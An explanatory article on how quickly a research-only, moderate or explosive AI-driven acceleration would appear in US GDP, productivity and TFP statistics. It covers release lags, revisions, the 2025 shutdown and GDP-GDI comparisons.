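# How long an AI takeoff would take to appear in GDP and productivity statistics

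## What GDP and productivity measure, and three kinds of AI acceleration

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the standard measure of how much an economy produces, and productivity statistics compare that production with the labor and capital that went into it. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles GDP, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses BEA's data to calculate productivity. Economists would look to both for evidence of an AI takeoff, a period in which AI systems do so much of the work of improving AI, or of producing everything else, that progress becomes far faster.

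If the leading AI companies doubled the pace of their research this quarter, no line in the national accounts would measure that progress directly. The closest lines record what companies spend on research and development (R&D) and on software. Other lines would change only if the faster research altered something that people buy, build or sell. Whether and when the acceleration would appear in official figures therefore depends on what those figures cover, how large the acceleration is, and what counts as detecting it.

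### What the national accounts count

BEA's *Fundamental Concepts* (2019) defines GDP as the market value of the goods, services and structures that the economy produces in a given period. BEA can calculate it by adding up what final users spend, the incomes that production generates, or the value added of every industry, which is the industry's output minus the goods and services from other producers that it used up. The three totals are equal in principle, but the spending and income totals differ somewhat in practice because they rest on different source data. The American concepts align closely with the United Nations' System of National Accounts (BEA 2026), so the definitions hold with small differences in most other countries.

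Nominal GDP values production at current prices. If an economy bakes 100 loaves at $2 each one year and 103 loaves at $2.10 the next, its nominal GDP rises from $200 to $216.30, or about 8 percent. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes by dividing nominal GDP by a price index called the deflator. Prices rose by 5 percent, so the deflator rises from 1.00 to 1.05, and real GDP in the second year is $206, up 3 percent. Headlines about economic growth almost always refer to real GDP.

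An actual economy makes many things whose prices move differently. BEA divides most detailed series by a price index of their own and then combines the quantities with a Fisher formula:

Quantity index = √[(Σp₀q₁ / Σp₀q₀) × (Σp₁q₁ / Σp₁q₀)]

Here p and q are prices and quantities, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the earlier and later periods. The formula averages two measures of the change in quantities, one that weights the goods by their old prices and one by their new prices.

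Measured real growth depends heavily on the deflators. BEA treats an improvement in quality as an increase in quantity, so the accounts should record a better product at an unchanged price as a fall in price. If an AI company's receipts rise from $100 million to $110 million and the deflator for its services rises by 10 percent, its real output has not changed. With the same receipts and a flat deflator, real output has grown by 10 percent. If statisticians conclude that each subscription now does much more and the deflator falls by 20 percent, real output has grown by 37.5 percent.

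GDP also counts a product only once, when it reaches its final user. BEA illustrates this with a new car. Suppose a tire plant sells $600 of tires to a carmaker, which sells the finished car for $30,000. GDP rises by $30,000, because the car's price already includes the tires, which are an intermediate input. Adding up all sales would count the tires twice and the rubber in them three times. In 2007, US gross output, which includes this duplication, was $26.2 trillion, while GDP was $14.5 trillion.

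*Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) points out that the AI services firms use at work are also intermediate inputs. If an American law firm pays an American AI company $1,000 more and bills its clients the same amount as before, the AI company's value added rises by $1,000, the law firm's falls by $1,000, and GDP doesn't change. GDP rises once the law firm handles more cases with the same staff, or once the people it no longer needs produce something elsewhere.

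Investment goods are not subtracted in this way. BEA counts a purchase as fixed investment, and so as final spending, if the asset is used in production for more than a year. It has treated software this way since 1999 and R&D since 2013. The boundary between investment and intermediate input is thus a convention that statisticians occasionally revise, and AI spending includes both.

### Labor productivity and total factor productivity

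Labor productivity is real output per hour worked. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output in the nonfarm business sector grew at an annual rate of 3.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and hours grew at 0.1 percent, so productivity grew at 3.6 percent. An annual rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. Productivity rose by roughly 0.9 percent within the quarter.

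The business sector, as defined in BLS's *Productivity Measures*, excludes general government, private households and nonprofits that serve households, all of which GDP covers. BEA estimates the output of these sectors mainly from what they pay their workers, so measured output moves with measured input, and measured productivity growth stays near zero even if they become more efficient. A government laboratory that used AI to double its discoveries would therefore add nothing directly to the headline productivity figure.

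Output per hour can rise simply because each worker has more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) removes that effect, along with the effect of a more skilled workforce. BLS calculates it as what remains of output growth after subtracting the growth of inputs:

TFP growth = output growth − (labor's share of costs × growth of labor input) − (capital's share of costs × growth of capital input)

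For example, BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that in 2025 output in the private nonfarm business sector grew by 2.6 percent, labor input by 1.1 percent and capital input by 2.7 percent. With cost shares of about 0.6 for labor and 0.4 for capital, combined inputs grew by 1.7 percent. That leaves TFP growth of 0.8 percent, allowing for rounding.

Labor productivity in the same sector rose by 2.2 percent in 2025. More capital per hour contributed 0.9 percentage point, changes in the make-up of the workforce 0.4 point and TFP 0.8 point. Data-center construction can therefore raise labor productivity without raising TFP. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, warns that a temporary surge of investment can give a misleading signal about the economy's long-run path. TFP is a better measure of technological change, but because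 it is a residual, it also includes returns to scale, the movement of resources between firms and errors in measuring output or inputs.

### Three kinds of acceleration

People have used the word "takeoff" for events of very different sizes, and the statistics would respond to them very differently.

In a research-only acceleration, AI research speeds up sharply while the rest of the economy hardly changes. AI systems write the code, run the experiments and help design their successors. An acceleration that began inside AI companies would look like this at first, and nobody knows how long that phase would last.

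A moderate economy-wide acceleration raises annual productivity growth by about one percentage point. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, wrote for the Economic Innovation Group in August 2026 that earlier general-purpose technologies (those with uses across most of the economy, such as electricity or the computer) raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 points for a decade or two. The forecasts for AI that Sytsma cites range from 0.1 to 1.5 extra points through 2040. If growth rises from 2.2 to 3.2 percent, output per hour is 1 percent higher after one year than it would otherwise have been, and 10 percent higher after ten years.

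Explosive growth means that GDP doubles in four years or less, which requires growth of about 19 percent a year. At 2.5 percent a year, doubling takes 28 years. Some writers reserve the word "takeoff" for explosive growth and define it by GDP doubling times, though others dispute this choice. In his Economic Innovation Group essay, Syverson finds no economy-wide precedent for even an extra 5 to 10 percentage points of productivity growth a year.

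In the more extreme scenarios that Sytsma mentions, automating AI research leads to very rapid productivity growth, so a research-only acceleration could turn into explosive growth, with or without a moderate phase in between.

### When an acceleration is unambiguous

An acceleration is unambiguous when growth is outside its normal range, the acceleration remains after the figures are revised, and analysts can attribute it to AI.

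Real GDP growth normally swings by as much as four percentage points between quarters, so one extra point is invisible in any single quarter. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts annual rates of 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 4 percent in the second, 0.2 percent in the fourth and 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Growth measured over a longer span varies less. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026 but 2.1 percent over the preceding four quarters, the figure in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

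Revisions can change a figure by as much as a moderate acceleration would. Growth in the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4 percent in BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) and 4.3 percent in BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). These are two vintages of the same figure, meaning versions published on different dates. Because growth is stated at an annual rate, the 0.9 point gap amounts to only about 0.2 percent of the quarter's GDP, but it is nearly as large as an acceleration of one point. Annual figures are revised too. BLS first put private business TFP growth for 2024 at 1.3 percent, then raised it to 1.5 percent nine months later (BLS 2025) and to 1.6 percent in the March 2026 release.

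Productivity growth can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI. US labor productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022. In the Economic Innovation Group essay, Syverson thinks AI may be contributing by now but doubts that it was the only initial cause, because the pick-up began while AI investment was still small and followed a pandemic-era rise in business formation and job changes. He also found that sectors that had adopted more AI tended to see a larger pick-up in their contribution to productivity growth, but the relationship was too weak to rule out chance. Retail weakened it considerably because it had a large productivity gain but used relatively little AI. Growth of 19 percent a year would have far fewer plausible explanations other than AI.

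### From event to evidence

Five steps separate a speed-up in AI from evidence that passes these tests: economic effect, recording, publication, revision and recognition.

Research has little effect on GDP and productivity statistics until it changes the economy outside the laboratory, which can take decades. Sytsma recounts that electric motors became available to factories in the 1880s and 1890s, but US productivity growth did not pick up until the 1920s, after factories had rearranged their production lines around the motors.

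Recording a change requires surveys, classifications and price indexes that can capture it. Coyle and Poquiz write that conventional statistics "tell the story of transformation only with long lags", because all of these need updating first. Statistical agencies do not yet collect data on which AI services firms buy, and existing surveys tend to group such purchases with other software. BEA is still exploring a separate account for AI production. Anything the agencies miss at this step may never appear in the figures unless they later change their methods and revise past data.

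BLS released its first productivity figures for the third quarter of 2026 on November 5, about five weeks after the quarter ended. It publishes TFP annually, and released the 2025 figures on March 19, 2026.

The agencies later revise their published figures, sometimes going back years. BEA (2026) describes an annual update that covered every quarter from the start of 2021 to the start of 2026.

Recognition requires enough observations to tell a new trend from several good quarters, and enough agreement among economists about its cause. It usually begins before revision has finished, so the total delay is usually shorter than the sum of the five delays.

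## When official figures are published

BEA publishes three estimates of each quarter's GDP, roughly one, two and three months after the quarter ends, and keeps revising them for years. BLS's productivity releases follow about a week after the GDP estimates. Figures for separate industries, where an economist would look for an effect of AI, take between three months and two and a half years to appear.

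### Quarterly GDP and labor productivity

The third quarter of 2026 ended on September 30. BEA released its advance estimate of GDP on October 29, after 29 days. The second estimate, which adds corporate profits, followed on November 25, after 56 days, and BEA has set the third for December 23, after 84 days. The third release is the first to break GDP down by industry and by state, so there is no official GDP figure for industries such as computer services or law until almost three months after a quarter ends. BEA revises the third estimate again in later years, although older texts, such as a Census Bureau article (2018), call it "final".

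BLS publishes labor productivity twice for each quarter, in a release called *Productivity and Costs*. The first figure comes out about a week after the advance GDP estimate, and the revised figure about a week after the second GDP estimate. For the second quarter of 2026, BEA released the second GDP estimate on August 26, and BLS scheduled its revision for September 3, 65 days after the quarter ended.

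BLS calculates productivity using BEA's output figures, so an error in the first GDP estimate carries over into the first productivity figure. BEA first estimated GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 2.0 percent, then lowered it to 1.6 percent. BLS also lowered its productivity figure, a change Quartz (2026) attributed to weaker output.

### What the first estimate rests on

Much of the data that the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) would like to use does not exist 29 days after a quarter ends. Its *Updated Summary of NIPA Methodologies* (2025) lists what BEA uses at that point for each component of the national income and product accounts (NIPAs), the tables that contain GDP. For some components, BEA has sales or spending data for the quarter itself. For others, it uses an indicator that usually moves with sales, most often the wages that an industry pays, or a "judgmental trend",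 in which analysts extend the recent path of the series.

| Component | Basis of the advance estimate | First estimate with survey data on sales or spending |
|---|---|---|
| Most consumer goods | Monthly retail sales | Advance |
| New cars | Units sold times average price | Advance |
| Commercial buildings | Construction spending survey | Advance |
| Most private health care | Wages, trade sources, judgmental trend | Second |
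| Legal, telephone and internet services | Wages, judgmental trend | Second |
| Purchased software | Extrapolation without the services survey | Second |
| Sports centers, clubs and museums | Wages, judgmental trend | Third |
| Bank charges and fees | Judgmental trend | Third (from banks' regulatory reports) |

Consumer services came to $13.6 trillion in 2024, or 47 percent of GDP. BEA has good early data for some of them. It estimates restaurant spending from the monthly retail survey, household electricity from kilowatt-hours and prices, and casino gambling from state gaming commission reports. Health care is much larger, at $3.3 trillion, but BEA bases most of its first estimate on wages, trade sources and trends.

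Services have this weakness because the Census Bureau surveys retailers and builders every month but most service companies only every quarter. The Census Bureau's *Quarterly Services* page calls its Quarterly Services Survey the only timely indicator of revenue and expenses in the service industries it covers. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, an early, less detailed version of the results goes into the second GDP estimate, and the full results go into the third. The Census Bureau estimated that the share of GDP covered by the survey had grown from 9 percent at its start to more than 20 percent by 2018.

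The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) relies on the same survey to estimate spending on purchased software. Until 2017, it had no survey data on software receipts before the third estimate. When the Census Bureau announced its early report on services, BEA planned to use it for purchased software in the second estimate, but the advance estimate would still be made without it. The surveys of companies' research spending arrive even later.

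For a month or two, estimating sales from wages gives these services the same measurement problem that government output always has. If law firms used AI to handle 5 percent more work in a quarter with the same lawyers on the same pay, an estimate based on wages would show no growth. If they cut their payroll by 5 percent and handled the same work, it would show a fall in output that had not happened. BEA also uses trends and trade sources, which reduce the error, and the survey receipts later correct most of it. But the first estimate is weakest when output grows faster than the workforce, which is the change an economist would be looking for.

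BEA's first GDP estimate already uses survey data on spending for commercial buildings, so it covers the construction of a data center better than it covers the legal or medical work that the data center's customers do with it.

### Annual and industry figures

Each September the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) replaces many of its quarterly sources with more complete ones and changes some of its methods. This annual update usually revises estimates for the previous five years (BEA, 2026). For health care and several other services, however, BEA's methodology uses the Census Bureau's annual survey of service companies only for years before the two most recent. The September 2025 update therefore still relied on the quarterly survey for 2023 and 2024.

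About every five years, BEA carries out a comprehensive update that adds detailed results from the Economic Census, which covers years ending in 2 and 7. The most recent update, in September 2023, used the 2017 census, so those results were added six years after the year they describe.

BLS publishes TFP for the whole private economy fairly quickly. The 2025 figure came out 78 days after the year ended. The figure for the latest year is preliminary and lacks detail on capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) breaks capital down into software, research, equipment and other assets only through 2024. In that year, software, research and other intellectual property contributed 1.6 points of the 2.7 percent growth in capital input, with research alone contributing 0.7 point. That breakdown was not yet available for 2025, when AI companies were spending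 far more. BLS usually revises the total after BEA releases its annual update. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revised total factor productivity 2024* (2025), published in December 2025, was one such revision.

Industry productivity takes longer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *News Releases* page gives the latest dates:

| Figure | Latest year covered | Release date | Delay after the year ended |
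|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity, wholesale and retail trade | 2025 | May 28, 2026 | 5 months |
| Labor productivity, manufacturing and mining | 2025 | June 24, 2026 | 6 months |
| Labor productivity, 30 selected service industries | 2025 | August 26, 2026 | 8 months |
| TFP, 21 major industries | 2024 | December 19, 2025 | 12 months |
| TFP, 86 detailed manufacturing industries | 2023 | June 24, 2026 | 30 months |

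The most useful detailed source is a joint BEA-BLS account that divides the economy into 63 industries and splits the growth of each into contributions from capital, labor and TFP. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Integrated BEA-BLS Industry-Level Production Account, 1997–2024* (2026) appeared on April 27, 2026, almost 16 months after the end of 2024. It took that long because BEA finished its 2024 industry output figures in September 2025, BLS updated the capital and labor figures in March 2026, and the two agencies then had to combine them.

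Growth in the account did speed up, with real value added rising 2.68 percent a year from 2021 to 2024, compared with 2.28 percent from 1997 to 2021. Labor accounts for the whole increase, since its contribution rose from 0.51 to 1.13 percentage points while TFP growth fell from 0.66 to 0.60 percent. Software capital contributed 0.29 percentage points a year, up from 0.19, and research capital contributed 0.24, up from 0.12.

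BEA also found that nine of the 11 industries that used AI most had faster TFP growth than the economy as a whole between 2021 and 2024, though it does not claim that AI was the cause. It identified these industries from business surveys for 2019, 2022 and 2023. The most detailed official account of AI and growth available in April 2026 therefore relied on growth data that ended 16 months earlier and data on AI use from 2023 or earlier.

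Updates can also shorten the historical record. The account began in 1987 in most earlier editions but now begins in 1997, because BEA's 2023 comprehensive update left fewer years of historical industry data. Losing those ten years makes it harder to judge how much an industry normally varies.

### The 2025 shutdown and weaker surveys

These dates apply only when the agencies are open. A 43-day government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 stopped most of their work, and releases did not return to their normal schedule until the following spring.

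The Bureau of Economic Analysis cancelled its advance estimate of GDP for the third quarter of 2025 and published a single "initial" estimate on December 23 in place of the usual first two (*Economic Release Schedule Updates*, 2025). The first official figure for the quarter, growth of 4.3 percent, therefore came out 84 days after the quarter ended, about when the third estimate normally does.

The productivity figure came out even later. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Schedule of Releases and Revisions for Productivity Program* listed November 6 as the release date for the third quarter, but the figure appeared in the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) on January 8, 100 days after the quarter ended. Productivity had grown at a strong annual rate of 4.9 percent, so anyone watching for an acceleration had to wait two extra months for a figure that might have been relevant.

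The delays carried over into the next quarter because the agencies depend on one another's data. The Census Bureau moved its early trade and inventory indicators for December from January 28 to February 19 (*Advance Economic Indicators Press Release Schedule*). The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) moved the advance GDP estimate for the fourth quarter from January 29 to February 20. It also postponed the second estimate because it would not have enough source data in time. It eventually set the second estimate for March 13 and the third for April 9. The Bureau of Labor Statistics released fourth-quarter productivity on March 5, 64 days after the quarter ended (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Its first-quarter figure was due on May 7, a return to the usual interval of about five weeks.

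Some figures never appeared. BLS cancelled the consumer price index release for October 2025, as the US Inflation Calculator records, and TradingView's *Schedule for US economic data delayed by government shutdown* lists no Employment Situation report for that month. An agency can process late questionnaires, but it cannot collect October's shop prices in December. BEA uses consumer prices to deflate spending, so a missing month of prices also makes real GDP estimates less reliable.

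The share of people and companies that answer the surveys has also gradually fallen. The response rate for the household survey, which BLS uses to measure the unemployment rate and the hours of the self-employed, fell from about 90 percent in the early 2010s to below 70 percent by 2025. For the survey of job openings, it fell from about 60 percent before the pandemic to about a third. In 2025 BLS also stopped collecting consumer prices in Lincoln, Nebraska; Provo, Utah; and Buffalo, New York, explaining that it makes such cuts when its resources no longer cover the work. Lower response rates and smaller samples make the figures noisier, though they don't delay their release, so it takes more quarters of data to detect a new trend.

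### The United Kingdom, the euro area and China

China's National Bureau of Statistics usually publishes quarterly GDP within about 20 days of the quarter's end, well before BEA does. Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, publishes a first figure for the euro area after about 30 days, a second after about 45, and a breakdown by industry and type of spending after about 65. The British Office for National Statistics publishes its first quarterly estimate after around six weeks.

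Britain also publishes monthly GDP figures, which the United States does not. If output accelerated in January 2027, the first British figure covering that month would come out in mid-March, about six weeks before the first American one. But monthly figures are very erratic, and an estimate made after 20 or 30 days relies on even more extrapolation than BEA's.

### An acceleration that begins on January 1, 2027

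Suppose US growth speeds up on January 1, 2027. The table lists what the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) would publish about the first quarter, and then about 2027 as a whole. The GDP dates in 2027 come from BEA's *Release Schedule*. Dates marked with an asterisk are projections that assume both agencies keep to the timing of their latest releases.

| Date | Release | Time since January 1, 2027 |
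|---|---|---|
| April 29, 2027 | GDP (Advance Estimate), first quarter | 118 days |
| Early May 2027* | Labor productivity, first figure | 4 months |
| May 27, 2027 | GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits | 146 days |
| Early June 2027* | Labor productivity, revised | 5 months |
| June 25, 2027 | GDP (Third Estimate), with industries and states | 175 days |
| Late August 2027* | County employment and wages | 8 months |
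| September 30, 2027* | Annual update, including the first quarter | 9 months |
| Late January 2028* | GDP for the year 2027, first figure | 13 months |
| March 2028* | TFP for 2027, preliminary | 15 months |
| May to August 2028* | Labor productivity by industry for 2027 | 17 to 20 months |
| December 2028* | TFP by major industry for 2027 | 24 months |
| March 2029* | Contributions of software and research capital in 2027 | 27 months |
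| April 2029* | Industry production account including 2027 | 28 months |
| June 2030* | TFP in detailed manufacturing industries for 2027 | 42 months |

The first GDP figure would come almost four months after the acceleration began and would reflect only about half of it, because quarterly growth compares average output in one quarter with the average in the quarter before. If annual growth rises by one percentage point on January 1, output is 0.25 percent above its old path by the end of March but averages only about 0.125 percent above it over the quarter. That adds half a point to first-quarter growth at an annual rate. The full point first appears in the second-quarter figure, which BEA will release on July 29, 209 days after the acceleration began.

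Annual figures dilute a new trend in the same way. Output in 2027 would average about 0.5 percent above its old path. If all the extra growth came from TFP, the TFP growth figure published in March 2028 would be half a point higher than otherwise. The full point would first appear in the figure for 2028, published in March 2029.

A jump from 2.5 to 19 percent growth would be much easier to see. First-quarter growth would be about 10 percent at an annual rate, higher than in any ordinary quarter, although the advance estimate might be lower because BEA extrapolates some services from wages. If the acceleration were confined to research, the only sign in the April release might be somewhat higher investment.

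Waiting one more month would improve the data. The second GDP estimate, on May 27, is the first to include survey data on receipts for many services and for purchased software, and the revised productivity figure in early June is the first to use those data. If AI had raised the output of law firms or clinics without raising their payrolls, the June revision would be the first headline productivity figure that could reflect the gain based on measured sales.

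More complete data would take years to enter GDP. Under its present methods, BEA would not replace the quarterly survey of service companies with the annual one in its 2027 health-care figures until September 2030. An Economic Census will also cover 2027, and if BEA takes as long to use the results as it did for 2017, they will enter GDP in 2033.

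## How much the figures change after publication

In the BLS figures available in early March 2026, annualized labor productivity growth averaged 4.0 percent over the last two quarters of 2025. By November, revisions had lowered that average to less than 3 percent, a reduction as large as the increase a moderate economy-wide acceleration would produce.

### Why the agencies revise

Many revisions come from data that arrive late. Jonathan Pingle, an economist at the bank UBS, told Marketplace (2023) that one survey of retailers might have a few thousand responses in the first month and more than 10,000 a month later. Tax records take much longer. According to BEA's latest revision study, *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024), income tax statistics first enter the accounts in the second annual update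 after a given year, which for 2025 means September 2027.

Updates to the seasonal adjustment also change the figures. Shops sell more in December and builders do less in January, so the agencies remove the usual seasonal pattern before they calculate quarterly growth. Each additional year of data changes their estimate of that pattern. If BEA decides that more of a typical fourth quarter's output is seasonal, it lowers growth in that quarter and raises it in others, while the total for the year hardly changes.

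Productivity figures change when payroll data are revised, because BLS uses those data to estimate hours worked. It estimates employees' hours mainly from a monthly survey of employers, but nearly all employers also file reports for unemployment insurance taxes. BLS compiles these reports into an almost complete count of jobs about five months after each quarter. Once a year, it resets the survey's employment level to match the count, a step called benchmarking. If the count shows 0.5 percent fewer jobs than the survey did, and output and hours per job stay the same, the revision raises output per hour by 0.5 percent. In March 2026, BLS updated its productivity figures with revised payroll data and new seasonal factors.

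The tax records also replace BEA's early estimates of wages. Fixler and colleagues found that the annualized growth rate of employee compensation changed by an average of 2.9 percentage points when these records arrived.

Finally, BEA sometimes changes its definitions. When it began counting software as investment in the late 1990s, it raised the level and growth of GDP in earlier years. Business spending on software had reached 1.7 percent of GDP by 2012. According to Fixler and colleagues, such changes have generally raised measured growth.

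### How errors in output and hours combine

Errors in output and errors in hours both affect productivity growth:

Revision to productivity growth ≈ revision to output growth − revision to hours growth

Suppose BLS first reports that output grew by 2.5 percent and hours by 0.5 percent, which makes productivity growth 2.0 percent. Better data then show that output grew by 3.0 percent and hours did not grow at all. The two half-point errors add up, so productivity growth is revised by a full point, to 3.0 percent.

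When output and hours are revised in the same direction, the revisions partly cancel in productivity growth. In January 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output had grown at an annual rate of 5.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and hours at 0.5 percent. By November it had lowered output growth to 4.7 percent and hours growth to 0.2 percent. Its estimate of productivity growth therefore fell by 0.4 point, from 4.9 to 4.5 percent, while its estimate of output growth fell by 0.7 point.

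If the errors in output and hours are unrelated, the error in productivity has a standard deviation of √(σ² for output + σ² for hours). If each has a standard deviation of 0.5 point, for example, the standard deviation for productivity is about 0.7 point.

The sector that BLS covers, nonfarm business, accounted for about 76 percent of nominal GDP in 2025. If BEA underestimates GDP growth by 0.9 point and all the missing output comes from this sector, it underestimates the sector's output growth by about 1.2 points.

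### What past GDP revisions looked like

Nobody can observe the true value of GDP, so BEA checks its early estimates against the latest ones, which use more complete data. Fixler and colleagues did this for 1999 to 2022. They calculated the mean revision, which shows whether early estimates tend to be too high or too low, and the mean absolute revision, which shows the typical size of a revision regardless of direction.

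| Early estimate of real GDP growth | Mean revision to the latest estimate | Mean absolute revision |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, advance | 0.00 point | 1.21 points |
| Quarterly, second | −0.08 point | 1.18 points |
| Quarterly, third | −0.17 point | 1.19 points |
| Annual, from the third quarterly estimates | −0.06 point | 0.37 point |

The quarterly figures are annual rates. The advance estimate missed the latest figure by an average of 1.2 percentage points, though the overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. BEA (2023) gives a similar average miss of 1.3 points for 1996 to 2022.

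Waiting two months for the third estimate barely reduced the eventual revision. The second and third estimates contain better data on services, but most of the revision comes later, in the annual and comprehensive updates.

Revisions made within the first three months have become smaller. *The Reliability of BEA Statistics* (BEA 2026) reports that real GDP growth changed by an average of 0.52 percentage point between the advance and third estimates from 2000 to 2024, and that these changes have more than halved since 2010–2014. Fixler and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the Census Bureau delivering data on trade, inventories and services earlier. Smaller early revisions do not show that later revisions have also become smaller. Large early revisions still happen. Estimated growth for the third quarter of 2026 was revised from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, twice the average change between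 the advance and second estimates.

BEA also found that from 1999 to 2022, its advance and latest estimates agreed 97 percent of the time on whether nominal GDP was rising or falling. This is an easy test because nominal GDP rarely falls. It does not measure how often the advance estimate correctly showed growth speeding up.

Revisions are much larger for some parts of GDP than for the total. Estimates of real investment in equipment, software and research changed by an average of 4.7 points between the advance and latest versions, and estimates of investment in commercial structures by 8.3 points. Estimates for consumer services changed by only 1.0 point. Early figures for data centers and software are therefore among the least reliable in the accounts.

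Annual growth is more reliable because new seasonal factors do not affect it and an error in one quarter often offsets an error in another. The average revision of 0.37 point may be too low. For the annual real GDP figures that BEA published in later updates, the study gives average revisions of 0.6 to 0.7 point, even though those figures used better data. The study's nominal figures show no such jump, so 0.37 point is probably the better guide.

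### Recent productivity figures

The November 2026 release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) included BEA's annual update and revised the productivity growth estimates for every recent year. The table compares its figures for the nonfarm business sector with some earlier BLS figures. Quarterly growth rates are annualized.

| Period | Earlier figures, in order of publication | Figure in November 2026 |
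|---|---|---|
| Year 2024 | 3.0 percent | 3.2 percent |
| Year 2025 | 2.2, then 2.1 percent | 2.3 percent |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.3, then 4.1 percent | 4.2 percent |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9, then 5.2 percent | 4.5 percent |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8, then 1.8 percent | 1.2 percent |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.3, then 0.8 percent | 1.4 percent |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4 percent | 2.1 percent |
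| Third quarter of 2026 | None | 3.6 percent |

In early March 2026, CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* recorded US productivity growth of 2.2 percent for 2025. BLS soon lowered the figure to 2.1 percent, according to the text of its release in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, and raised it to 2.3 percent in November. The November release also raised growth for 2024 by 0.2 point, so the slowdown between the two years remained 0.9 point. A revision affects an apparent acceleration only if it changes growth in one period more than in the other.

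The productivity estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025 changed most. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first reported productivity growth of 2.8 percent, with output up 2.6 percent and hours down 0.2 percent. BLS later lowered its estimate of output growth to 1.5 percent and then to 1.0 percent, but left the figure for hours unchanged. These revisions removed more than half of the productivity growth it first reported.

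An unchanged second estimate is weak evidence that a productivity figure is final. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put productivity growth for the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4 percent on August 6 and left it unchanged on September 3, when it had BEA's second GDP estimate. In November it raised the figure to 2.1 percent, entirely because output was revised up.

Estimates of growth over four quarters can also change substantially. In January 2026, BLS reported that productivity in the third quarter of 2025 was 1.9 percent higher than a year earlier. By November, BLS had revised that increase to 2.7 percent, after adding revised payroll data in March, BEA's annual update in the autumn, and other routine revisions. Together, these changes moved growth from below average to above average.

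The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the same productivity table on September 3, before an annual update, and on November 5, after it. Between the two editions, quarterly productivity growth in the business sector, which includes farms, changed by an average of 0.5 percentage point across the ten quarters from the start of 2024 to the middle of 2026. The largest change was a full point, for the first quarter of 2025. Growth over four quarters changed by an average of only 0.2 point. Hours were barely revised in either case, so nearly all the changes came from output. Ten quarters and one update are a small sample, and these averages leave out earlier and later revisions.

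At the end of November, BLS's estimate of productivity growth for the third quarter of 2026 was still 3.6 percent. BLS calculated it from the advance GDP estimate, before BEA raised GDP growth by 0.9 point, and will publish a revision on December 8. If the estimate of hours worked does not change, the new GDP figure implies productivity growth of roughly 4.5 to 4.8 percent, depending on how much of the extra output came from nonfarm businesses. Productivity growth over four quarters would rise only from 2.1 percent to about 2.3 or 2.4 percent.

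### Gross domestic income as a check

Gross domestic income (GDI) measures the same total as GDP by adding up wages, profits, taxes on production and other incomes. BEA calculates it from largely separate data, so each can be used to check the other, and a real acceleration should eventually appear in both.

GDI usually comes out with the second GDP estimate, but fourth-quarter GDI comes out with the third because BEA lacks timely data on profits. Fixler and colleagues found that growth in GDI changed by an average of 1.9 points from the third to the latest estimate, compared with 1.3 points for nominal GDP. Growth in corporate profits changed by 16.6 points.

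Recent quarters show how far apart the two measures can be. These are real growth rates at an annual rate.

| Quarter | Date of the figures | GDP | GDI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | December 2025 | 4.3 percent | 2.4 percent | 3.4 percent |
| First quarter of 2026 | May 2026 | 1.6 percent | 0.9 percent | 1.3 percent |
| Second quarter of 2026 | August 2026 | 1.5 percent | 2.2 percent | 1.8 percent |
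| Second quarter of 2026 | November 2026 | 2.2 percent | 2.3 percent | 2.2 percent |
| Third quarter of 2026 | November 2026 | 4.3 percent | 4.4 percent | 4.4 percent |

In BEA (2025), growth in the third quarter of 2025 looked exceptionally strong when measured by spending but ordinary when measured by income. The 1.9-point gap was almost twice the size of a moderate acceleration.

When GDP and GDI differ, at least one of them is wrong, but the gap doesn't show which. In August 2026, BEA (2026) put second-quarter GDP growth 0.7 percentage point below GDI growth, and it later raised GDP growth to nearly match. In 2024, Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that BEA had instead raised national income for 2023, by almost $559 billion, which brought GDI closer to GDP. That revision was about 2 percent of the economy, as much as a moderate acceleration would add to output in two years.

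BEA also publishes the average of GDP and GDI, reasoning that their separate errors should partly cancel. Fixler and colleagues conclude that the average is more reliable than either measure alone, but their figures only partly support this. The average changed by 1.4 points between the third and latest estimates, less than GDI but slightly more than GDP. The average may still be closer to the truth, because small revisions don't prove that a figure is accurate.

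Productivity has an income-based check as well. BLS calculates the output of nonfinancial corporations, which produce about half of GDP, from their costs and incomes. In November 2026, it lowered its estimate of their 2025 productivity growth from 2.9 to 2.1 percent and raised its estimate for all nonfarm businesses from 2.1 to 2.3 percent. The two measures now roughly agree for 2025, but for 2024 they moved further apart, to 2.4 percent for corporations and 3.2 percent for nonfarm businesses.

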